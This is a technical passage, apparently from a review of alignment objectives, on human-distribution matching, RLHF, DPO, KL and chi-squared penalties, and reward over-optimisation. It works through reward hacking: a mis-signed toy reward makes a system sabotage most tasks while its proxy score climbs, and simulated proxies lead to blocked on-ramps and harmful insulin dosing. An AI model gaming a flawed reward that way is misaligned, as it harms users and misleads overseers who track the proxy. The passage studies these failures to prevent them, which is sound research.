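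*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison across countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. The paper measures the similarity between a model's answers and a country's as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. They tested one Anthropic model, and its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America.

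The model's answers could be far even from those of the population they matched best. When it had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. Asking the model to answer as a Russian could produce a caricature. For example, it then called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable with probability 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians do. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring its answers closer to Russian opinion.

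### Does later training narrow the spread?

Newer models show the same loss. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on seven datasets, most of them about human responses. The tuned version was further from the target distribution in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergences for GlobalOpinionQA.

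| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

The last column shows that later training doesn't have to cause the damage. Spectrum tuning is ordinary likelihood training on many varied answers to the same task, so it minimises a forward divergence to a deliberately broad target. The base models look better here than they would in use, because they put only about half their probability on valid answers and the comparison leaves out the rest.

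*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found that most of the narrowing came before preference training. Ziaei gave models short descriptions of real people from 12 countries and asked them to predict those people's answers to six questions from the World Values Survey. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers, so 1 is ideal.

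| Stage of training | Accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After preference optimisation | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| Preference-optimised model, then tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 |

Supervised fine-tuning removed half the spread, and preference optimisation restored a little of it. Tuning on the survey with a preference method made the model more accurate but reduced its spread further. For Nigeria, the final model kept only 11% of the human spread, compared with 70–87% for rich Western countries. These figures use each model's single most likely answer, which tends to understate variety. However, sampling from the survey-tuned model raised its spread only from 0.50 to 0.51. A reward designed to encourage the right distribution instead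 cut a smaller model's spread to 0.21.

Part of the trade-off between accuracy and spread is not specific to language models. In the airport example, the best guess about any one person is "yes", so a predictor optimized for individual accuracy will make the public look unanimous. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found narrowed spread in ordinary supervised models too. It also found that removing safety training widened one language model's spread from 0.85 to 0.90 of the human figure but narrowed another's from 0.67 to 0.45. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that better agreement with individuals can come with a worse fit to the population.

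A model may also be able to describe a distribution that it cannot act out. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 59 economic questions. In one condition, models answered as individual participants and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, models stated what percentage of people would choose each option. The base version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 had an average error of 0.274 when answering as participants and 0.223 when stating percentages. The tuned version's errors were 0.427 and 0.185. Giving all four options equal probability would give an error of 0.271, so the tuned model estimated public opinion fairly well but had a larger error than an even split when answering as participants. Tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups about twofold, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

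This weakens the case for matching, because a system that can report that opinion is split 60 to 40 has less need to reproduce that split in its own answers. Reporting may also come to require less real data. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains models on how opinion shifts between groups. Their predictions are closer to the true distribution than the training data is, and the method uses up to 69% less real data.

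Moral judgements show a similar gap. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares models with commenters on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The best single models differed from commenters by 25 percentage points, on average, in how often they called the behaviour acceptable. The models did well when commenters agreed with each other, but on the most evenly split dilemmas the gap was about 34 points, and the models often gave the same verdict every time. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values mentioned in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' ten most common. Giving models sets of values drawn from human explanations improved the match by 64%. But the reference here is people who comment on Reddit, and it isn't obvious why anybody else should want moral advice that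 follows the same distribution.

A model can score well and still disagree with the reference population in a way that matters. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) points out that two distributions can have similar shapes and still differ on the most likely answer. If 51% of a country favours a law and a model favours it 49% of the time, the divergence is tiny, but a referendum would pass the law while most of the model's answers would oppose it.

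### When matching is appropriate

Matching the human distribution is clearly right when the aim is to simulate people, for example to try out a survey before paying for a real one. It also makes sense for questions of taste. If a million people ask for a wedding song, varied answers are better than giving everyone the most popular one.

Contested policy questions are a harder case. A system that advises much of a country and always takes the same side could shift public opinion. Matching the reference distribution avoids that, but each user sees only one answer and doesn't know that the system might easily have given the opposite one. An answer that sets out the main positions usually seems fairer to the person asking.

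Matching the human reference is a mistake for factual questions, because it reproduces common falsehoods such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A system would do better to give the correct answer and, when relevant, mention how common the false belief is.

Matching is worst for decisions about rights. Suppose 20% of the public would stop a religious minority from building a place of worship, and a council lets a matching system decide planning applications. The system would reject one in five of the minority's applications for a reason that should never count, even though most of the public would allow the building. It would also treat identical applications differently. The minority has little influence over the reference, too. If it makes up 1% of the population, it supplies about 1% of the answers, even to questions about how others should treat it.

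Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model that matches the human distribution gives common opinions more often even if they are harmful, and they suggest excluding unreasonable answers first. That would deal with the planning applications, but somebody has to decide what is unreasonable. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe rather than a benchmark for a similar reason, since nobody should want a model to match racist views more closely.

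### Combining groups

Any reference for a widely used system has to combine groups, and the weight each group gets can decide the result. In the question about democracy and the economy, an American reference favours democracy, but one that gives the United States, Russia and Turkey equal weight favours the economy, with 58%. Pretraining weights people by how much text they have written, which is hard to defend as a way of representing them.

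The direction of the divergence matters here too. Suppose two equally large groups choose between three plans:

| | A's plan | B's plan | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Group B | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Lowest average forward divergence | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Lowest average reverse divergence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Minimising the average forward divergence gives the ordinary average of the two groups' distributions, as with Ortega and Braun's experts. Minimising the average reverse divergence makes each plan's probability proportional to the geometric mean of the groups' probabilities, which favours plans that both find acceptable. A plan that either group would never choose gets a probability of zero, so each group has a veto. This can protect a minority from persecution, but it also lets a small group block a reform that everyone else wants.

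The best-known argument for adding up people's utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. In the version given in *The Sign Estimator* (2025), each person's preferences between gambles fit a utility function, and society's preferences do too and treat everyone alike. If society is also indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities.

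But this is an argument for adding utilities, and a human distribution contains only frequencies. If the 60% who want the airport would each gain 0.1 and the 40% who oppose it would each lose 1, the total loss from building it would be more than six times the total gain. A sum also doesn't show who loses. A policy worth 1 to nine people in ten and nothing to the tenth has a higher average than one worth 0.8 to everybody, but anyone who cares most about the worst off would choose the second. Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of welfare functions that ranges from maximizing the average to maximizing the welfare of the worst off, but a developer still has to choose one.

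### How much welfare pooling can lose

Developers usually learn what people want by pooling everyone's comparisons between pairs of answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much this can lower average welfare. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 5, someone picks an answer with utility 1 over an answer with utility 0 about 99.3% of the time.

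Suppose 20% of users value a special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β at 5, the minority nearly always votes for the special answer, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time because the difference matters little to them. The two effects almost cancel, so every answer wins about half its comparisons. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the pooled comparisons can't distinguish them, however many the developer collects.

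From examples like this, Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

once there are many possible answers. For a β of 5 this is 2.53, so even the best method might achieve only 39% of the possible welfare. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat on average in head-to-head votes, reaches this limit exactly. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a single reward to everyone's comparisons and then maximises it. Its distortion is higher, though still at most the square of that limit if nothing keeps the system near a reference policy.

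Staying close to a reference can make RLHF far worse. Suppose β is 10 and there are three answers. Nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one user in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Almost all the comparisons involve C, and both A and B almost always lose to it. The few users who prefer B choose it so reliably that B loses slightly less often than A and gets a slightly higher reward.

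This does no harm if the system can answer C. But suppose the reference policy splits its probability between A and B and practically never produces C. A KL budget of 0.69 nats lets the system move entirely to A or to B, but not make C common. RLHF moves it to B, which has an average utility of 0.0002, although A has an average utility of 0.1, 500 times as much. Gölz and colleagues show that in cases like this the loss grows exponentially with β. Distortion compares a method only with the best policy within the same budget, so the factor of 500 doesn't include the loss of C, which had a utility of nearly 1.

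A reference taken from human text could well neglect a good answer in this way, since few people may ever write the explanation that most people would find clearest. The extreme numbers aren't necessarily typical, though, because the example requires comparisons that mostly involve an answer the reference policy almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does this badly when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a reply whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

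Nash learning doesn't settle the matter either. Its guarantee covers the average user but doesn't extend to subgroups, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out. Systems that know something about their users can serve different groups differently, which avoids some of the pooling of preferences. But people belong to several groups at once, and ten overlapping groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, few of which would have enough data to learn from. Tailoring also doesn't help with shared decisions, such as whether to build an airport, because everyone gets the same outcome.

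### A distribution over value systems

Maximum entropy morality spreads an AI system's credence over many value systems and updates it by minimizing relative entropy. Each probability represents how plausible a value system is, which may be quite different from how many people hold it.

Suppose a system gives credence 0.5 to a view on which only humans matter, and 0.3 and 0.2 to two views on which animals also matter. New arguments then justify a total credence of 0.6 in the two views that include animals. The minimum relative entropy update changes the credences to 0.4, 0.36 and 0.24, a relative entropy of 0.02 nats from the original credences. The two views that include animals keep their ratio of 3 to 2, because the arguments didn't bear on which of them is better.

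A value system that starts with zero credence can never gain any, since any increase would have infinite relative entropy. The proposal therefore opposes certainty about values, especially any plan to fix a final morality now and build it into a powerful AI system. It also places firm constraints on the updating. The system should keep options open, record why its values changed, prevent any one agent from dominating the rest, and maintain a minimum level of welfare for everyone who already matters morally. Humans would continue to do the moral thinking, and the system would protect the conditions they need to do it.

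This avoids a serious problem with matching, because a cruel opinion doesn't gain credence by being popular. But nobody can measure the new reference. A pollster can check whether 60% of people want an airport, but no survey can show whether the credence in animal-friendly views should be 0.6. The proposal also leaves open what counts as moral evidence, and whoever controls the supply of evidence can steer the result. It recognises this danger and suggests independent checks and a traceable record of all the evidence used.

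The proposal also needs a way to turn the credences into decisions. A simple average lets one value system with enormous stakes outweigh all the others, so possible remedies include putting the systems on a common scale, giving extra weight to serious losses, and allowing a limited number of vetoes. Combining groups of people involves much the same choices. The suggested starting point is our present moral views, and people disagree about those.

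### Who gets to choose

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that we can judge a system's alignment only by asking whether it is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. Misalignment can arise because the objective is wrong, because people can't see what the system is doing, or because the people involved want different things. Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others, so a system could match its reference perfectly and still serve one group at another's expense.

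LaCroix distinguishes the people on whose behalf a system acts, such as its developers and users, from those it merely affects. Predictive policing systems, for example, use past arrests as a proxy for crime, and the communities the police watch most closely are the least able to correct these systems. If a developer used past police decisions as the human reference, those communities would appear in the data only as people whom officers stopped or arrested. With more data of the same kind, the developer could estimate officers' behavior more accurately, but the communities would still have no say.

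LaCroix concludes that alignment is a problem of governance, which institutions have to manage continually by deciding who sets the objectives and how affected people can contest them. This suggests that a developer shouldn't decide alone how much weight to give Russia or a religious minority, and that people who object to the weights need a way to get them changed after the system is in use. It doesn't determine what the weights should be.

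## How does the objective compare with maximising a reward?

A developer who doesn't want to choose a population to match can instead score outcomes and train a system to score highly. Developers usually train language models on a mixture of matching people and maximising a reward. Training on the mixture also minimises a relative entropy, to a target that combines a reference policy with a reward. The two approaches differ in where they get information about values, and therefore in whose mistakes the system inherits.

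### Two objectives and a mixture

Pure matching minimises the divergence between a system and a human reference. Its only evidence about what is good is how often people do things. Pure reward maximisation maximises the average reward, so all its information about values comes from the reward.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising a reward destroys variety even if the reward is perfect. If one text has the highest reward, the best policy is to write that text every time, because giving any probability to another text lowers the average reward. Language models trained this way to translate, summarise or tell stories became less fluent and more repetitive.

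Pure matching has a different problem, which is that it copies people's common mistakes as well as their rarer good work. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes but write code like the few people who write it very well.

The usual compromise for language models is to maximise

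average reward − β × D(system‖reference),

where β is the price, in units of reward, of each nat of reverse divergence. The reference is normally a model that the developer has already fine-tuned on good responses. It is therefore a model of people and not the people themselves, and Cohen and colleagues' warning about the gap between the two applies. To estimate the divergence, the developer samples responses from the system and averages the difference between the log-probabilities that the system and the reference give them.

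### What the mixture aims at

The best policy under the mixture has a simple formula. For each response a, let

target(a) = reference(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where r(a) is the reward and Z is the sum of reference(a) × exp(r(a)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives

r(a) = β log [target(a)/reference(a)] + β log Z.

Now substitute this expression for the reward in the mixture. The reference cancels, which leaves

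average reward − β D(system‖reference) = β log Z − β D(system‖target).

The system's behaviour affects only the last term, which is zero when the system matches the target and lowers the total otherwise. So the target is the best policy, and training on the mixture is the same as minimising the reverse divergence from it. Korbak and colleagues prove this for β equal to 1, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a general version.

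The log-probability of a response under the target is its log-probability under the reference plus r/β, minus a constant, so the information about values from the reference and the reward adds up. If every response has the same reward, the target is the reference, and the objective is just to match it in reverse relative entropy. As β falls towards zero, the reference matters only for breaking ties in reward and for ruling out responses it gives zero probability.

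A reward can also act as a filter, where some responses are forbidden and all others get the same reward. The target is then the reference with the forbidden responses removed. In the running example, forbidding sabotage raises the relative entropy to the reference by only 0.001 nats. A developer could get the same result without any training by discarding each response that contains sabotage and sampling again.

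The formula is older than language models. Zeng and colleagues trace it to theories of human choice in which people maximise a reward minus a penalty for departing from a default, perhaps because they can process only so much information. A developer who accepts such a theory can derive a reward from a human reference by looking for the one that makes the recorded human choices most likely. The result depends on the theory, for the reasons that Armstrong and Mindermann give.

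Korbak and colleagues conclude that the divergence, not the reward, explains why the mixture works. They argue that maximising reward without a divergence produces degenerate text, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. This explains well why the text stays fluent. But the targets of those methods also include people's preferences in some form, and any improvement over the reference has to come from those preferences. Also, when β is small, the target can be nearly as concentrated as the policy that maximises reward alone.

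### Learning from comparisons without a separate reward

Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a system on human comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It uses the rearranged formula above, which expresses the reward in terms of the best policy's probabilities.

Raters' choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, so the term β log Z, which nobody can easily calculate, cancels. If σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b is

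σ( β log [system(a)/reference(a)] − β log [system(b)/reference(b)] ).

The developer adjusts the system to make the recorded comparisons as likely as possible under this formula. This is maximum likelihood again, so it minimises a forward divergence from people's judgements about pairs of responses, rather than from their own behaviour.

If nine in ten raters prefer helping to declining and β is 1, DPO multiplies the reference's odds of helping rather than declining by nine, from 2.3:1 to 21:1. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning and was much simpler to run.

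The simplification leaves behaviour outside the comparisons unconstrained. If the comparisons never include sabotage, the formula depends only on the ratio of helping to declining. A system that sabotaged 99% of tasks, and helped 21 times as often as it declined in the rest, would fit the data equally well. Training starts from the reference, so the system is unlikely to end up there, but the formula would not correct it if it did. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so responses outside the data became more likely. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has some protection against this, because the developer measures the divergence on what the system itself writes.

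### A reward with one mistake

Suppose people value helping at 1, declining at 0 and sabotage at −10. If the reward is correct and β is 1, the target helps on 86% of tasks, declines 14% and sabotages about one in 48 million. It diverges from people by only 0.07 nats.

Now suppose the developer gets one sign wrong, so that the proxy reward for sabotage is +10. The table shows the target for several values of β.

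| β | Help | Decline | Sabotage | Divergence from people (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 71.9% | 27.8% | 0.25% | 0.002 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 73.6% | 25.7% | 0.6% | 0.010 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 72.1% | 18.7% | 9.3% | 0.35 | 1.65 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 7.9% | 1.2% | 90.9% | 5.98 | 9.17 | −9.01 |

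At β equal to 1, the system sabotages 91% of tasks. People help 700 times as often as they sabotage, but the proxy scores sabotage 9 points higher, which multiplies the odds of sabotage relative to helping by e^9, or about 8,100. Training worked perfectly, with zero divergence between the system and its target, so the system's divergence of nearly 6 nats from people comes from the target.

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only that number would think the system was improving. Sabotage rises abruptly, from 9% to 91%, as β falls from 2 to 1.

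If the human reference gives a response a probability of one in a thousand, making that response certain produces a relative entropy of 6.9 nats, whether the response is sabotage or a brilliant solution. A penalty weak enough to let the system adopt rare, excellent responses therefore also lets it adopt equally rare harmful ones, and only the reward distinguishes the two.

The penalty guarantees that no response becomes more than e^(R/β) times as likely as under the reference, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. With rewards between 0 and 10, a developer needs a β of 4.3 to match the tenfold cap of a 0.1-quantilizer, and the system then sabotages 0.8% of tasks. With a β of 0.1, the cap is e^100, which is too high to offer any protection.

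### Rewards that leave something out

A reward can also go wrong by leaving something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, where the reward includes only some of the things people care about. In the paper's example, the designer of a system that recommends online content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only revenue and engagement in the reward. Revenue is the easiest of the four to measure, and well-being is the hardest.

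People's overall utility in this example is the sum of the four quantities, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are equal at 5. But the proxy is still rising there, so the system continues. If the quantities can't go below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

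Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles into a stable state, every quantity missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. They also give exact conditions under which people's utility eventually falls below any given level, provided the missing quantities can fall far enough. Roughly, resources must be too limited for gains in one thing to make up for unlimited losses in another. This condition seems to hold for many things people value, though the model also assumes that the system optimises indefinitely and that everything competes for the same resources.

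They show that people can do better by updating the reward regularly, or by stopping the system from changing what the reward doesn't mention. A human reference partly provides the second protection, because human behaviour reflects many concerns that nobody thought to list. An editor choosing articles doesn't normally sacrifice all variety for revenue, so a system that stays close to the editor won't either. This protection weakens as β falls, as does the protection against sabotage.

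### Measuring over-optimisation

In both examples, the true value rises a little and then falls as the system optimises the proxy harder. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in language models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward instead. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on that model's judgements.

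They optimised the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N sampling. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting policy, the gain in true reward was close to

d(a − b d) for best-of-N sampling, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-N using data with N up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to an N of 60,000, or about 10 nats.

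The formulas imply that the gain falls to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks for best-of-N, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies and more data gave better results, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than none. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-N for the same gain, so they warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimise. They also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalty allowed a higher proxy reward but did not measurably improve the true reward. They acknowledge that this result may depend on the training settings, but it suggests that the penalty mainly controls how much training changes a system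 and does little to make those changes better.

Over-optimisation also occurs in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods well, with GPT-4 judging the responses. Correcting for the length of responses didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

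How large a divergence should a developer allow? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the amount of preference data. They assume that the true rewards of responses are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. If the system learns from M comparisons and has a budget of K nats, its gain in true reward is at most

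s × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, then 100,000 comparisons support a budget of about 7.6 nats, and a million support 9.9. Beyond that, a larger budget can't add to the best possible gain, and the system risks exploiting errors in its reward model.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human raters and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable reward closely followed the square root of log M, which rises by only 40% over that range. The results rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root, but are less decisive about the exact formula, because log M without the square root fitted the smallest proxies about equally well. The researchers tested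 best-of-N and an idealised version of the KL-penalised optimum, and left human raters and actual policy training to later work.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If the reward follows a bell curve under the reference, a system limited to K nats of relative entropy can raise its average reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations, so a gain of ten standard deviations takes at least 50 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this limit no longer holds when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

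Suppose the probability that a response's proxy reward exceeds x is 1/x³. One response in a billion then scores above 1,000. If the system raises the total probability of such responses to 1%, its average reward rises by about 10 or more, and its divergence from the reference is 0.15 nats. It can get the same increase with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats by giving responses that score above a million a total probability of one in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, a system can make its average reward arbitrarily high while keeping the divergence below any limit above zero.

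In the earlier formula, Z is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists and no penalty is strong enough. If the huge rewards are errors and the true value has light tails, a tiny divergence also means almost no improvement in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name is a little misleading, since the resulting system is no better than the reference but doesn't necessarily do terrible things.

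If the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value rises without limit as β falls. Without independence, this can fail. Suppose a proxy is accurate for very good and very bad responses but noisy for mediocre ones. Even if its errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, the responses with extremely high scores will be mediocre ones with large positive errors.

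Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings of tokens with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13.35 nats of relative entropy and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, far from the large gain for little relative entropy that the theorem describes. They couldn't search every possible text, and later reward models may differ.

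So heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those proxies depended on the true value, because the features that the proxies overrated also made responses worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

Limiting the range of the reward prevents this failure but can create another. Real profits and losses are heavy-tailed, so if a developer limits a trading system's reward in this way, the system has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

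### Stronger penalties

The KL penalty is weak against rare responses because it grows only with the logarithm of how much likelier they become. The chi-squared divergence removes the logarithm:

χ²(system‖reference) = the sum over all responses of system(a)² / reference(a), minus 1.

For the system that sabotages 91% of tasks, the KL divergence is 6 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 826. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance under the human reference, a chi-squared limit of 1 allows it at most about 0.1% of the time, whereas a KL limit of 1 nat allows it up to 9.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues define the chi-squared divergence as half the quantity used here.

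Under a chi-squared penalty, a response's probability relative to the reference grows in proportion to its reward instead of exponentially. The table shows results for both penalties on the proxy with the wrong sign. The values of β aren't comparable between the two penalties, so the relevant comparison is between the best result from each.

| Penalty | β | Help | Sabotage | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
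| Reference only | | 70.0% | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| KL | 10 | 71.9% | 0.25% | 0.69 |
| KL | 2.9 | 74.9% | 2.4% | 0.51 |
| Chi-squared | 1 | 80.2% | 0.6% | 0.75 |
| Chi-squared | 0.36 | 98.2% | 1.4% | 0.84 |
| Chi-squared | 0.1 | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0.49 |

The KL penalty doesn't raise the rate of helping above 75% at any strength, because sabotage takes over first. It also never improves the true value by even 0.01. The chi-squared penalty allows a real improvement despite the mistake in the reward, but it can still fail if the mistake is larger. If the proxy gave sabotage 1,000 points, the system would sabotage half of all tasks at a β of 1.

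Huang and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence in a variant of DPO called χPO. DPO uses the logarithm of a response's probability relative to the reference. χPO adds the relative probability itself to that logarithm, a one-line change to the code. They chose chi-squared because it measures how far a reward model's errors can grow. If the reward model's mean squared error is e² on responses from the reference, its average error on responses from the system is at most about e√(1 + χ²). No comparable limit holds for the KL divergence.

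From this they prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the reference covers well. The number of comparisons it needs grows with 1 + χ² for that policy. For example, χPO needs about 500 times as much data to compete with a policy that always gives a response the reference gives one time in a thousand as it does to compete with one that always gives a response the reference gives half the time. They also construct a case in which DPO does badly for every β, because any β small enough to use the reward properly also lets the system favour a response that the data never covered.

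The theorem assumes that the reward has a limited range, that raters choose according to the standard model, and that the network can represent the best policy. It protects against errors caused by too little data. If raters consistently prefer flattery to honest criticism, more comparisons will only teach the system to flatter more reliably.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) apply the penalty to the situations a system gets into as well as its actions. In one of their examples, a system gives insulin to people with diabetes, and its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the distribution of actions, but the shortfall accumulates until patients' glucose is far outside the healthy range.

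They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy. If the correlation is c, and we measure gains in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/c) × [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) χ²)],

where χ² compares how often the two policies visit each situation and take each action there. Even the proxy that rewards sabotage has a correlation of 0.36 with the true reward, because the two disagree about only one response in a thousand. In that example, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.03 points for the chi-squared penalty with a β of 1, and the actual gain is 0.055.

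Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in simulations with deliberately flawed proxies. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and a system trained without a penalty learned to make cars block the on-ramps so that the motorway stayed clear. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Glucose (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
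|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the disasters in the second row. For glucose, almost all the further improvement came from including situations in the penalty, and little came from switching from KL to chi-squared. In a language-model experiment, each episode was a single response, so including situations made no difference. The chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a gap smaller than the variation between KL runs.

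These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could find only because they knew the true reward. The theory recommends a strength that depends on the correlation c, which a developer also can't measure without the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a proxy. Penalising changes in the situations reached is likely to matter more as language models do longer tasks, because small changes in each action can then add up, as they did with insulin.

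### Current use of the penalty

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, as of 2026, most implementations of training on human preferences still use the KL penalty, while many other ways of restraining the training have been used in one model and dropped from the next. The reference is usually the instruction-tuned model, but it can be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. In that case, the system may be close to its reference but far from human behaviour.

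OpenAI also rewarded InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, for predicting pretraining text well. The objective therefore includes a forward divergence from human writers as well as the reverse divergence from the reference. OpenAI added this reward because the model had become worse at some standard language tasks.

Some reinforcement learning now omits the penalty. Olmo 3, the open model whose loss of diversity Karouzos and colleagues traced, had none in its later reinforcement learning. Omitting it makes most sense when the developer can check answers automatically, as in mathematics, because the reward is then less likely to mis-score unusual responses. It is riskier when the check is a proxy, such as a set of tests that a program can pass without doing what the user wanted. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favours writing the program as a human programmer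 would.

A system trained without the penalty can still stay close to its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that reinforcement learning tends to settle on a solution close to the original model even when many other solutions would score as well. How much a model forgot of its earlier tasks correlated closely with its divergence from the original, measured on the new task. The book also describes a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues, in which directions switched from absolute to relative after training. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%.

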